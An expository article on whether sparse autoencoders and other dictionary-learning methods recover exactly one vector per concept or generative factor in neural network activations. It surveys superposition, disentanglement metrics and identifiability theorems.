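# One dictionary vector per concept: the hypothesis and how it fares on neural networks

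## What the hypothesis says and where it comes from

A sparse dictionary is a set of vectors chosen so that each data point is approximately a weighted sum of a few of them. Interpretability researchers learn such dictionaries from neural networks' internal states, hoping that each vector will represent one intelligible thing. They have to choose the number of vectors before training, and a natural guess is one for each factor that generated the data, or one for each concept the network uses. This guess combines several claims, some of which can be true while others are false.

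### Activations, directions and superposition

A neural network processes its input in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The list produced for a particular input is the layer's activation vector. A layer of 512 neurons produces 512 numbers, which define a point in a 512-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a fixed mixture of neurons, so moving along it raises some neurons' values and lowers others in constant proportions.

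A single neuron in a neural network often responds to several unrelated properties of the input, which makes the network harder to interpret. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

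Elhage, Hume and colleagues had already set out a likely explanation in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). A feature, in this explanation, is any property that the network itself represents, whether or not people have a name for it, and each feature is assumed to have its own direction. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, but it has room for many more that are nearly at right angles. In superposition, the network uses these overlapping directions to store more features than the space has dimensions.

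The overlap has a price. Suppose the features have values f₁, …, fₙ and directions w₁, …, wₙ of length 1, and the activation vector is their weighted sum. Projecting that vector onto wᵢ gives

wᵢ · x = fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ

The first term is the feature's true value, and the rest is interference from other features that are present. For example, three unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart, have pairwise inner products of −0.5. If only the first feature is present, with value 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, removes this interference completely. If the first two features are both present with value 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and after the ReLU both features have half their true value. So the scheme works when features are sparse, meaning that few of them occur together.

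Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress artificial feature values and restore them. Given five features and two dimensions, a network trained on features that were usually present kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, meaning rarely present, the network represented more of them, in directions that were not all at right angles. Representing these extra features requires the ReLU. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes the smallest case, with two features in one dimension. It reports that a decoder with a ReLU recovers both features almost perfectly as they become sparser, while every purely linear decoder leaves at least half the variance of each unexplained.

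Elhage and colleagues suggested from these experiments that a network in superposition behaves like a noisy simulation of a much larger imaginary network with a neuron for every feature. The later hypothesis inherits this idea. If the description is literally true, the larger network has a definite number of neurons, and a method that undid the superposition would recover them individually. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this carries over from toy models to real networks.

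### Learning the dictionary

The usual model for undoing superposition is

x ≈ Dz + b

Here x is an activation vector with d entries, and D is a table with d rows and m columns. Each column is a dictionary vector, and m is the dictionary size. The vector z holds m weights, nearly all zero, and b is a constant offset. The number of nonzero weights, k, is the sparsity. Training must find both D and the weights from a large collection of unlabeled activation vectors.

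When m is larger than d, infinitely many choices of z reproduce the same x, and even with few vectors the axes are arbitrary. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, explains why sparsity helps. If two weights are both in use on every input, one can rotate the pair of vectors within their plane and adjust the weights to reconstruct the data equally well, so neither vector has a stable meaning. If most inputs need only one of the two, nearly every rotation makes both weights nonzero, so the original pair is the sparser description. Even with sparsity, the order of the vectors is arbitrary, and so is their scale unless the trainer fixes it. Any method that uses only reconstructions also cannot distinguish two features that always occur together from a single feature.

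This model predates its use on neural networks. *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (Olshausen and Field, 1996) applied it to photographs of natural scenes. The learned vectors resembled small oriented edges, much like the patterns that simple cells in the mammalian primary visual cortex respond to. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) took up the case in which the code has more elements than the input has effective dimensions. Olshausen and Field judged the learned vectors by how closely they matched what simple cells respond to. Nobody had a list of the true causes of a photograph, and the question of whether the dictionary had the right number of entries did not arise in its current form.

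For language models the standard tool is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network that learns a dictionary by reconstructing another network's activations. It works in two steps:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

The first line is the encoder. It subtracts the offset, multiplies by a learned table E, adds learned thresholds c, and sets negative results to zero. The second line is the decoder, which rebuilds the activation from the dictionary vectors. A latent is one unit of the SAE, made up of a dictionary vector and the encoder rule that decides when it is active. Training minimises

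‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + … + |zₘ|)

The first part penalises bad reconstructions, the second penalises large or numerous weights, and λ sets their relative importance. The penalty adds up the sizes of the weights because a count of nonzero weights provides no useful gradient for training. Fixing every dictionary vector at length 1 prevents training from lowering the penalty just by growing the vectors and shrinking the weights.

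Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a 512-neuron layer, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 vectors. They chose SAEs over stronger dictionary-learning algorithms, partly because a stronger method might extract features that the network cannot itself recover from the activations. They acknowledged that even an SAE could in principle pick up patterns in the text that play no role in the network's computation, so they also checked how selected latents affected the network's predictions. The SAE's training loss has no term for those effects, or for concepts or factors, so if the dictionary vectors match anything meaningful, it is because meaningful things happen to give the sparsest accurate description of the activations.

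### Factors, features and concepts

The phrase "one vector per thing" leaves open what counts as a thing. An experiment with images of a teapot shows how much the answer can matter. In *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, Eastwood and Williams (2018) rendered 200,000 images of the teapot. For each image, they independently drew five numbers: the teapot's azimuth (the angle through which it is turned), its elevation, and its amounts of red, green and blue. These five numbers are generative factors, meaning the independent quantities in the process that produced the data. Eastwood and Williams then trained several models to describe the images with ten variables.

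Azimuth is a single number, but it runs around a circle, so a variable spread along a line has to break the circle at some angle. Several of the learned variables instead resembled functions such as the sine and cosine of the angle, so the models used several features where the renderer used one factor. A person looking at the same pictures would probably describe the pot as having its spout to the left, or as seen from behind. Such properties, which people can name and recognise, are concepts. The number of dictionary vectors that the teapot's rotation should get depends on whether one is counting the renderer's inputs, the model's internal variables or the viewer's words.

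Whichever list one picks, the hypothesis is that each item has exactly one vector and each vector stands for exactly one item, so the dictionary size equals the length of the list. In most of the literature, the hypothesis also includes the claim that a person would recognise what each vector stands for.

The number of variables can match the number of factors even when no variable corresponds to a single factor. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which K variables are linear mixtures of K factors, and every variable carries the same amount of information about every factor. A linear map still recovers all the factors perfectly. Correspondence can also hold when the numbers differ, for example if five vectors match five factors and fifteen spare vectors never fire. Human meaning is a separate property, and *Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning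 Disentangled Representations* (Do and Tran, 2019) points out that variables can be informative and statistically independent without being interpretable. Checking the number or the correspondence requires a reference list of factors, which in practice usually means using synthetic data. Checking human meaning requires people, or a language model standing in for them, to describe what a latent responds to and predict when it will fire.

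Eastwood and Williams introduced a precise measure of correspondence in their teapot paper. The paper belongs to research on disentangled representations, which aims for a code in which each variable follows one factor. They trained a second model to predict the factors from the learned variables and used it to build a table R, whose entry Rᵢⱼ measures how much variable i contributes to predicting factor j. Two scores summarise the table.

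Disentanglement measures how close each variable comes to predicting only one factor. The score for variable i is 1 minus the entropy of row i, after dividing the row by its total so that its entries add up to 1. Entropy measures how evenly the entries are spread, and here the base of its logarithm is the number of factors. A variable that helps to predict only one factor scores 1, and one that helps equally with all of them scores 0. With five factors, a variable that helps equally with two of them and with no others scores 1 − log₅ 2, or about 0.57. The average over variables gives more weight to those that matter more for prediction, so a dead variable has little effect on the average.

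Completeness is calculated for a single factor from column j in the same way, with the number of variables as the base of the logarithm. A factor captured by one variable scores 1, while a factor shared equally by two of ten variables scores 1 − log₁₀ 2, about 0.70. In a sparse dictionary, a vector for "blue square" lowers disentanglement because it depends on both colour and shape, while having several vectors for the same factor lowers completeness.

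InfoGAN, an image generator trained to keep its code recoverable from its images, scored highest on the teapots, with 0.91 for disentanglement and 0.87 for completeness using random forests as predictors. Principal component analysis, the classical linear method, scored 0.50 and 0.52. InfoGAN had ten variables for five factors, but it used three for azimuth and left three others dead or redundant. Eastwood and Williams expected some of this, since their ideal code with more variables than factors matches one variable to each factor and leaves the rest dead.

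Eastwood and colleagues later added a separate score for size, the number of factors divided by the number of variables, so that 1 means an exact match. They also found that larger codes captured more information about the factors than an exact match did. On photographs with seven known factors, an autoencoder with seven variables scored 0.92 for this information, one with ten scored 0.99, and one with 500 scored 1.0. Simpler predictors also sufficed with the largest code. These were general-purpose autoencoders, so the figures do not transfer directly to sparse dictionaries, but they do count against assuming that training will work best when the number of variables matches the true number of factors.

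### The argument from too few and too many

Bricken and colleagues (2023) gave the best-known statement of the idea that a trained language model contains a list of features that a dictionary can recover. They conjectured that there is "some idealized set of features" that dictionary learning would return if the dictionary size were unlimited, and called these the "true features". On this view, a smaller dictionary covers roughly the same range of features with less specific vectors.

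The conjecture makes a weaker claim about dictionary size than later summaries tend to suggest. Bricken and colleagues inferred that finding the "correct number of features" matters less than one might think, because a small dictionary would still usefully summarize the full list. They took no position on whether networks are in some fundamental sense made of features or features are just a convenient description after the fact.

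Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, hold that a dictionary can be ideal only if the number of learned vectors, m, equals the appropriate number of concepts for the layer, n. If m is smaller than n, either some concepts have no vector or some vectors have to represent several concepts. If m is larger than n, the surplus vectors either represent nothing and stay dead, or represent something that another vector already covers.

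This counting argument is correct by the pigeonhole principle, but how much it matters depends on what one takes n to be and how bad each fault is. A missing concept is lost to the analysis, and a vector with two meanings misleads whoever reads it. Dead vectors do little harm beyond wasting computation, which is why Eastwood and Williams's average gives them almost no weight. Someone who doesn't know n therefore has good reason to choose a dictionary that is too large rather than too small, provided the extra vectors stay dead.

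That proviso is doubtful. Consider a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six vectors are enough, one for each colour and one for each shape, but every coloured shape then needs two active latents. A dictionary of nine vectors can hold one for each combination, such as "blue square", and needs only one active latent per input, so its description is sparser. None of the nine vectors is dead, no two are copies, and a person could name every one. This outcome is called composition. Zhang and Wang's argument covers it only if the list of concepts has already been set to include colours and shapes but not blue squares. They do say that the list must be fixed at a stated level of detail, and that nobody can observe the whole list for open-ended language models.

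Having as many vectors as concepts is necessary but not sufficient. Zhang and Wang list five requirements: no redundant vectors, no missing concepts, one concept per vector, no dead vectors, and few active vectors per input. The last is separate from matching, because a dictionary could fit the concepts perfectly and still activate a thousand vectors on a single input, too many for a reader to use as an explanation. Across hundreds of SAEs, they found that the most heavily used latents were systematically less interpretable and more redundant, in some cases with no sign of a problem in existing metrics.

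Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call the ideal set of units canonical and define it as unique, complete and atomic. A set is unique if no variant would do as well, complete if it includes all the necessary features, and atomic if none of its units breaks down into smaller ones. In the example of coloured shapes, the nine-vector dictionary is complete but not atomic, since "blue square" breaks down into "blue" and "square". A dictionary without a vector for "triangle" is incomplete. Leask and colleagues also hope for units that people can understand, but none of the three properties requires this. Their experiments comparing dictionaries of different sizes lead them to doubt that SAEs find canonical units, but they leave open whether such units exist.

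### Smith's doubt about the list

*The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) makes the most developed case against expecting a finite list of true features. Lewis Smith, who worked on SAEs and was then on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, wrote it in a personal capacity. He distinguishes two readings of the idea that networks represent features as directions. On the weak reading, which he considers well supported, some or many features have their own direction. On the strong reading, all or the vast majority do. If the strong reading is true and every such direction has a single meaning that a person can understand, then a large enough catalogue of directions would describe the network completely. Smith thinks that few researchers would defend this view if pressed, but that much research proceeds as if it were true.

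Part of Smith's case concerns how finely to divide concepts. Is "dog" a simple concept, or a compound of all the breeds? If "greyhound" is a concept too, should it have its own vector or be a variation on the vector for "dog"? People can split and merge such concepts more or less at will, and Smith sees no reason to expect the world to have a preferred division. Letting the dictionary grow until it settles doesn't solve the problem, because a dictionary of unlimited width can devote one vector to each data point, an observation Smith credits to Leo Gao of OpenAI. This is a difficulty for the 2023 conjecture if "unlimited" is taken literally. To hold, the conjecture would need a range of dictionary sizes, short of memorisation, over which the vectors stop changing.

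A defender of the hypothesis could use the network's behaviour to decide how finely to divide concepts. Greyhounds would then need a feature of their own only if later layers treat them differently from other dogs. Bricken and colleagues had some support for this, since finer latents in their larger dictionaries went with different predictions about the next word. The criterion is reasonable, but a large language model may well make slightly different predictions for almost any two contexts, so the list of features would have no obvious end. With data from a renderer, the experimenter has fixed the factors, so the question of how finely to divide them has an answer, at least for the generative process.

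Smith's example of a loop counter concerns only whether dictionary vectors have human meaning. A program may keep a variable that counts how often it has repeated a step. The variable has one clear function, but it matches nothing in the program's input or output, and someone who looked only at the inputs that raise it would struggle to say what it was. A network could hold many such variables, each with its own direction. The dictionary would then have the right number of vectors, and they would correspond correctly to the network's variables, but a good share of them would still be unreadable to anyone who did not already understand the computation.

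Smith goes further, drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's argument that a system can know something without storing it as a separate item. He gives the example of AlphaZero, a chess program that searches through future positions. If it chooses one move over another because a deep search favoured that move, the reason belongs to the program as a whole, and there may be no internal state that reveals it. No dictionary of the program's internal states, however large, would then have a vector for that reason. It is an open question whether language models do much of this, and Smith would be surprised to find a literal tree search inside one. But the example shows that a catalogue of every direction in a network could still omit some of the network's knowledge.

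In a later review of his own post, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident and called the strong hypothesis wrong. He found it more defensible to claim that directions are the network's main internal format without promising that people can interpret them, though he remained sceptical of that too. In the discussion under the post, he also wrote that if the stronger versions were true, a wide enough or well-tuned SAE should converge on a fixed set of features, perhaps with a visible jump as the settings change. As far as he knew, nobody had found evidence of this even in toy models.

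## Theorems on when the true factors can be recovered

Several theorems concern whether dictionary learning must always produce the same set of vectors. They assume that a fixed list of factors generated the data. The factors are identifiable if any other list that explains the data equally well differs from the original only in order and scale.

A dictionary trained on a neural network can recover the true factors only if the network represents them in a suitable form in its activations and dictionary learning can then extract them. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, describe both steps as one chain of maps. Factors z produce an input g(z), such as an image, and the network f turns it into an activation vector x = f(g(z)). If the combined map from z to x is linear, then x is a weighted sum of fixed directions, one for each factor, as dictionary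 learning assumes. If the map is nonlinear, even a perfect dictionary learner will recover at best the network's own features, which may not be the factors. Even with a linear map, dictionary learning may not find the factors if several dictionaries fit the activations equally well.

### Independent factors and unrestricted mixing

Pierre Comon proved in 1994 that independent component analysis can recover the factors when they are independent and non-Gaussian and the mixing is linear. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that independence alone does not determine the factors when the mixing is nonlinear.

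A case with two factors shows why. Suppose a program draws an object's size s and brightness b independently from the same bell curve, centered at zero, and renders an image. Let u = (s + b)/√2 and v = (s − b)/√2. These are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A second program could draw u and v, convert them back to s and b, and render the image. Its images would have the same distribution as the first program's, but each of its factors would be a mixture of size and brightness. Nobody who sees only the images can tell which program made them. If the factors follow some other distribution, one can convert each to a bell curve by matching percentiles, mix them as above, and convert back.

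Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a general version in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. For any two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many transformations leave the joint distribution unchanged while making every new factor depend on every old one. A representation that perfectly separated the original factors would therefore be completely entangled with respect to the alternatives. They concluded that success requires assumptions about both the learning method and the data, not that the task is hopeless in practice.

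Locatello and colleagues then trained more than 12,000 models to test how much the assumptions built into existing methods help recover the factors. The models were variational autoencoders, which compress each image into a few noisy variables (ten in this experiment). They tried six methods for encouraging those variables to separate the factors, each with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds per strength, on seven data sets with known factors. The seed and the penalty strength seemed to matter more than the choice of method. Without labels, they could not pick out the good models, even when they reused settings that had worked on another data set. The penalties generally made the sampled variables less correlated, so the methods mostly achieved the independence they were designed to produce, but they did not reliably find the factors. Sparse dictionaries rely instead on linear mixing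 and few active factors, so this result isn't direct evidence against them.

Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, treat all such problems as attempts to identify a generative model, which consists of a distribution over concepts and a rule by which concepts produce activations. In their smallest example, the activation is 0 half the time and 1 the other half. One model has two equally common concepts, c, which always produces 0, and d, which always produces 1. Another model has a concept a, present three quarters of the time, and a concept b, present the rest of the time. Concept a produces 0 in two thirds of cases and 1 in the rest, and b always produces 1. Both models fit the activations perfectly, but an activation of 1 certainly came from d under the first model and is equally likely to have come from a or b under the second.

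Squires and Ravikumar's main theorem compares two sets of transformations of the concepts. The first contains those that keep the distribution of concepts within its assumed class, and the second contains those that keep the mixing rule within its assumed class. Under a technical condition on the mixing rules, the concepts are identifiable if the only transformations in both sets are harmless ones, such as reordering. If the mixing can be any invertible function, as in Locatello and colleagues' theorem, the requirement on mixing excludes almost no transformations. Requiring the mixing to be linear leaves far fewer, and an assumption such as sparsity can then rule out the harmful ones.

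### When a trained network encodes factors linearly

Labels provide information that the inputs alone do not. Klindt and colleagues rely on a 2024 theorem by Patrik Reizinger and others about classifiers whose inputs are generated from factors that cluster by class. If a continuous encoder and a linear readout together reach the lowest possible loss, the map from factors to activations is linear, no matter how nonlinear the map from factors to inputs is.

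Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, prove a similar result with a short central argument. Suppose the true probability of label y is proportional to exp(c_y · z), where c_y is a fixed vector for that label. The network's predicted probability is proportional to exp(u_y · h(z)), where h(z) is the activation vector and u_y is the readout for label y. At the lowest possible loss, the predictions equal the true probabilities. Taking the logarithm of the ratio for two labels, y and y′, cancels the normalising constants and leaves

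(u_y − u_y′) · h(z) = (c_y − c_y′) · z

The right side is linear in the factors, so every part of the activation that the readout uses to tell labels apart must also be linear in them.

Let r be the number of independent combinations of factors that the label probabilities depend on. Zhou and Klindt prove that in a layer with at least r dimensions, the part of the optimal activation that affects the labels is linear in the factors, while the rest is unconstrained. With fewer than r dimensions, the best encoder is generally nonlinear. They checked this with r = 8 and layers of 2 to 10 dimensions. Below 8 dimensions, a nonlinear encoder fitted the label probabilities better than a linear one, and with 8 or more, both fitted them almost perfectly.

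These theorems fit poorly with the usual account of superposition, in which the network itself compresses many features into a few dimensions. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that the 2024 theorem assumes as many dimensions as factors, although superposition is interesting because there are fewer dimensions than factors. Zhou and Klindt allow more factors than dimensions, but only if the labels depend on no more combinations of the factors than the layer has dimensions. The compression is then already present in the relation between factors and labels, and the network only has to copy it. If the labels depend on more combinations than the layer has dimensions, their theorem predicts nonlinear distortion instead of linear superposition.

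A language model is also a classifier, with the next word or word fragment as its label, but the theorem applies to it only loosely. The theorem concerns the layer that feeds the final readout, while researchers often train SAEs on earlier layers. It also assumes perfect training and probabilities of the stated exponential form. A language model has tens of thousands of possible labels and a few thousand dimensions, so r may not be small enough.

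There is some direct evidence of approximate linearity. Klindt and colleagues gave a vision network an image of an elephant, one of a pink ball, and one of both. The sum of the activations for the separate images resembled the activation for the combined image. Across ten examples, the resemblance was well above the baseline in the network's activations but not in the raw pixels. Ten examples are very few, and a rough resemblance is much weaker than the exact linearity in the theorems.

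Zhou and Klindt also describe a case in which no dictionary is necessary. Each neuron encodes exactly one factor if the layer has exactly as many neurons as there are factors, its activations are non-negative and as small as the task permits, and the factors follow a particular non-negative distribution. The result does not cover layers with fewer neurons than factors.

### Spark and restricted isometry

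Suppose x = Dz, where z is k-sparse, meaning that it has at most k nonzero weights. Even if D is known, z can be recovered from x only if no other k-sparse code gives the same x. If two different k-sparse codes z and z′ both give x, then D(z − z′) = 0. Since z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero entries, some set of at most 2k dictionary vectors is linearly dependent. Conversely, any linear dependence among 2k dictionary vectors can be split into two halves that give two k-sparse codes for the same point. Codes are therefore unique exactly when every set of 2k dictionary vectors is linearly independent.

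The spark of a dictionary is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of vectors, so the condition is that the spark exceeds 2k. Any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions are linearly dependent, so k can be at most d/2.

The three unit vectors in a plane from the earlier example, w₁, w₂ and w₃, are 120 degrees apart. Any two are independent, but w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 0, so the spark is 3. The condition holds for k = 1, since 3 exceeds 2, and each nonzero point on one of the three lines has only one code with one nonzero weight. The condition fails for k = 2. The point 2w₁ + w₂ also equals w₁ − w₃ and −w₂ − 2w₃, so it has three different codes with two nonzero weights each.

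An SAE avoids this ambiguity because its ReLU permits only non-negative weights, and 2w₁ + w₂ is the only one of the three codes without a negative weight. But the dictionary is still undetermined when k = 2 and the weights vary, because the data then fill the plane, and any three directions that surround the origin reproduce every point with two non-negative weights. With k = 1, the data lie along three rays, which determine the three vectors.

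Spark gives only a yes or no, and with noisy data, nearly dependent vectors cause nearly as much trouble as dependent ones. The restricted isometry property measures how far the vectors are from dependence by requiring ‖Dv‖ to stay close to ‖v‖ for every sufficiently sparse v. Uniqueness needs only the lower bound, ‖Dv‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for some γ > 0 and every 2k-sparse v. Two k-sparse codes whose reconstructions differ by ε then differ by at most ε/γ. For the three vectors in the plane with k = 1, the largest valid γ is √½, or about 0.71.

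### Recovering the dictionary as well as the code

Dictionary learning has to find D as well as z. From here on, the true dictionary has M vectors, of which at most K are active at once, and the learned dictionary has m vectors with at most k active. Hillar and Sommer (2011) prove in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* that if m = M, k = K, the true dictionary satisfies the spark condition, and the data are varied enough, then any learned dictionary that reproduces the data exactly is the true one, up to order and scale.

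The proof is easy for K = 1. Each data point is a multiple of one true vector, so the learned dictionary must contain a vector along the same line. Two true vectors cannot match the same learned vector, because they would then be parallel, which the spark condition rules out. Both dictionaries have M vectors, so the match is one to one.

For larger K, the argument first matches subspaces and then intersects them to find individual vectors. With K = 2, enough data points built from a₁ and a₂ force some pair of learned vectors to span the same plane. The same holds for a₁ and a₃. These two planes meet in a single line, the direction of a₁, so the two learned pairs must share a vector along that line. Repeating this recovers every true vector.

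Hillar and Sommer show that K + 1 random samples from every possible set of K vectors are enough, with probability one, to recover the true factors. With 512 vectors and 10 active at once, that is more than 10²¹ samples, whereas Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion. Computer experiments suggest that far fewer samples are enough in practice, at least when the compression is moderate. The theorem applies to an algorithm that has already succeeded in reproducing the data, and Hillar and Sommer leave open whether training will converge to such a solution.

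One of Hillar and Sommer's examples shows that a dictionary can correspond properly to its factors even if its vectors look meaningless. They multiplied patches of natural images by a random matrix that halved the number of dimensions, then learned a dictionary from the compressed patches. The dictionary vectors looked like noise, but when Hillar and Sommer correlated each learned weight with the original patches, the familiar oriented edges reappeared. For activation vectors, too, one learns more from seeing which inputs use a dictionary vector than from inspecting its entries.

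### When the assumed size is wrong

Nobody knows M for a real network, so a theorem that assumes m = M is of limited use. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) allows the learned dictionary to be larger than the true one and the data to be noisy. It assumes at most K vectors are active and considers a dictionary that reproduces the data to within a small error ε.

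Under their conditions, such a dictionary cannot have fewer than M vectors. If it has more, it still contains at least

M − (s − 1)(m − M)

of the true vectors, each with an error proportional to ε. The number s describes the variety of the data. Garfinkle and Hillar require a collection of K-vector combinations, with many samples from each, such that every true vector appears in exactly s combinations and is the only vector common to all of them. The vectors in any two of the combinations, taken together, must be linearly independent.

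A ten-by-ten grid of 100 true vectors gives an example with s = 2. The data contains combinations of the ten vectors in each row and of the ten in each column, and each vector is the only one in both its row and its column. A learned dictionary with 100 vectors must contain all the true ones. With 110 vectors, the theorem guarantees 90 of them, with 150 it guarantees 50, and with 200 it guarantees none. These are lower limits, and a larger dictionary could well contain all 100 true vectors and leave the rest unused. But the theorem doesn't guarantee this, so it only partly supports the common advice to choose a generous size and let the extra vectors go unused.

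Some upper limit on m is necessary, because an unlimited dictionary can memorise the data. The grid also shows that the data need not contain every possible combination, since twenty were enough. The proof still requires a very large number of samples from each combination, although Garfinkle and Hillar's small simulations almost always succeeded with a small fraction of that number.

### The cost of leaving vectors out

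Garfinkle and Hillar's lower limit on size holds only if the learned dictionary uses no more active vectors than the true one. A smaller dictionary might get by if it could use more of them at a time. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, put a price on this. They use the name "atomic" for the vectors of the true dictionary, and assume that it reproduces every activation exactly, with non-negative weights. Their Theorem 1 considers any other dictionary that also reproduces every activation exactly. It must be the true dictionary in a different order if any of these conditions holds:

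- it has the same size and the same maximum number of active vectors (m = M and k = K);
- it has a smaller maximum number of active vectors (k < K), whatever its size;
- it has fewer vectors and less than twice the maximum number of active vectors (m < M and k < 2K).

A dictionary that satisfies either of the last two conditions differs from the true one by definition, so no such dictionary exists. An exact dictionary with even one vector fewer than the true one must therefore use at least 2K vectors on some input. For example, if 30 true vectors are enough for every input, the smaller dictionary needs at least 60 on some input.

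The theorem also requires the activations to be varied enough, which Peng and colleagues call richness. For any set of K true vectors, each input that uses only vectors from that set has weights that form a point in a K-dimensional space. The activations are rich if, for every such set, these points do not all lie in finitely many subspaces of lower dimension. With K = 2, for example, the weights for each pair of vectors must not all lie on finitely many lines through the origin.

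The first step of the proof uses richness. For a given set of K true vectors, every activation built from them lies in the span of some k learned vectors, and there are only finitely many ways to choose those k. If each choice covered only part of the K-dimensional space, finitely many smaller subspaces would contain all the activations, contradicting richness. So a single choice of k learned vectors must cover the whole space.

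The rest of the proof is a matching argument that connects each true vector to the learned vectors in its own sparse reconstruction. Any group of up to 2K true vectors is linearly independent, so it must connect to at least as many learned vectors as it has members. Any group of up to K true vectors connects only to learned vectors within one set of k, so if k < 2K it connects to at most 2K − 1 of them. Peng and colleagues prove that these two facts about small groups imply that a group of any size connects to at least as many learned vectors as it has members. By Hall's marriage theorem, each true vector can then be paired with a different learned vector, so the learned dictionary has at least M vectors. A smaller dictionary must therefore have k ≥ 2K. Peng and colleagues used AI to help prove the final theorems, and verified their theoretical results in Lean, a language for computer-checked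 proofs.

If the data were rich, Theorem 1 would rule out the nine-vector dictionary of coloured shapes, which needs one active vector per input instead of two. The data are not rich because "blue" and "square" have the same weights every time they occur together, which puts every blue square at a single point. If blueness and squareness varied in strength independently, a single "blue square" vector could not reproduce every blue square, and composition would no longer be exact.

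Real text falls far short of richness, which requires every set of K features to occur together, with independently varying strengths and no other features active. If a network had 131,072 features with 128 active at a time, the number of such sets would have 440 digits. Many of these sets are also impossible. A text about greyhounds is also about dogs, so if both are features, no input can use a set that includes "greyhound" but not "dog". Strictly, no finite collection of texts is rich for K ≥ 2, because finitely many lines through the origin, one for each point, cover all the data. The condition is best treated as an idealisation, and the proof uses it only to ensure that the learned dictionary reproduces the span of each set. Peng and colleagues have two further theorems, for approximate dictionaries and for features arranged in hierarchies, that replace richness with other assumptions.

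Theorem 1 also restricts the competing dictionary, which has to satisfy the lower restricted isometry condition for its own k. This excludes a dictionary that contains vectors for "blue" and "square" as well as their sum for "blue square", since the three are linearly dependent. Hillar and Sommer's theorem has no such restriction. If m > M and k = K, Theorem 1 gives no guarantee, so Garfinkle and Hillar's weaker guarantee is the relevant one for oversized dictionaries.

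Another theorem in Peng and colleagues' paper, which restates an earlier result by Sitharam, Tarifi and Wang, gives a different price for missing vectors. For almost every choice of true directions, an exact dictionary of m vectors needs

k ≥ 1 + (d − 1)(M − m)/M

This follows from counting adjustable numbers. Choosing M directions in d dimensions takes M(d − 1) numbers. A learned dictionary of m vectors supplies m(d − 1), and the weights that rebuild the true directions add k − 1 for each direction. If the total is too small, the learned dictionary can match only exceptional arrangements of true directions. In 3,072 dimensions, leaving out a tenth of the vectors means using at least 309 at once. If only one vector in 100,000 is left out, this bound is very weak, and the doubling in Theorem 1 is a much stronger result. However, the directions in a trained network are not random, and training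 could produce one of the exceptional arrangements.

### How many features fit in d dimensions

The number of features a layer can hold depends on how the rest of the network reads them. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes two properties that researchers often conflate. Features are linearly represented if the activation is a weighted sum of feature directions. They are linearly accessible if each feature's value can be recovered, to within an error ε, by a fixed weighted sum of the neurons.

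If features only need to be represented linearly, classical results on compressed sensing apply. When at most k of m features are active, a constant multiple of k log(m/k) dimensions is enough to recover all their values exactly. The recovery is nonlinear because it involves finding the code with the smallest sum of absolute values that reproduces the activation.

Linear access requires more dimensions. Garg and colleagues prove that about k² log m dimensions are enough and that at least about (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary, again up to factors that depend on ε. They prove the upper bound using random directions. Each of the k active features can disturb a reading by at most its overlap with the feature being read, so the total error stays below ε if every overlap is below ε/k. Random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by around 1/√d, and keeping even the largest overlap below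 ε/k takes about k² log m dimensions.

The proof of the lower bound uses a table of how strongly each reading responds to each feature. The table's rank is at most d, but a theorem by Noga Alon shows that a table with ones on the diagonal and very small numbers elsewhere must have high rank. So if d is too small, every large enough group of features contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of connected points, then implies that some reading gets this much interference from at least 2k other features. At least k of them push the reading in the same direction, so an input containing only k of these features produces an error larger than ε.

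Both results allow the number of features to grow exponentially with d when k is fixed, which supports the idea of superposition. But that number falls steeply as k increases. With 4,096 dimensions and a permitted error of 0.5, the random construction in the proof can hold almost nine million features if at most four are active. If eight are active, it can hold only 55, fewer than the 4,096 that would fit if each feature had its own dimension.

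The largest SAEs that Peng and colleagues trained had 131,072 vectors with 128 active, and one of the models they studied had 4,096 dimensions. Ignoring constant factors, the formula for nonlinear recovery gives about 890 dimensions, well below the model's 4,096. The formula for linear access gives about 193,000, more than one dimension for each feature. Linear access may still be possible at those sizes, because the lower bound applies only when m is greater than 5k³/ε², which is not the case here. The formulas also cover the worst combination of features, whereas interference partly cancels on typical inputs.

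The gap matters for SAEs because their encoder computes each latent as one weighted sum followed by a threshold. Garg and colleagues show that adding a bias and an activation function to a linear readout does not greatly increase the number of features a layer can hold. So the activations may determine a unique sparse code that an SAE is too simple to compute. Klindt and colleagues cite a proof that SAEs cannot achieve optimal recovery, and experiments in which more powerful encoders recovered the codes better. However, Bricken and colleagues worry that such encoders could find features that the network itself cannot use.

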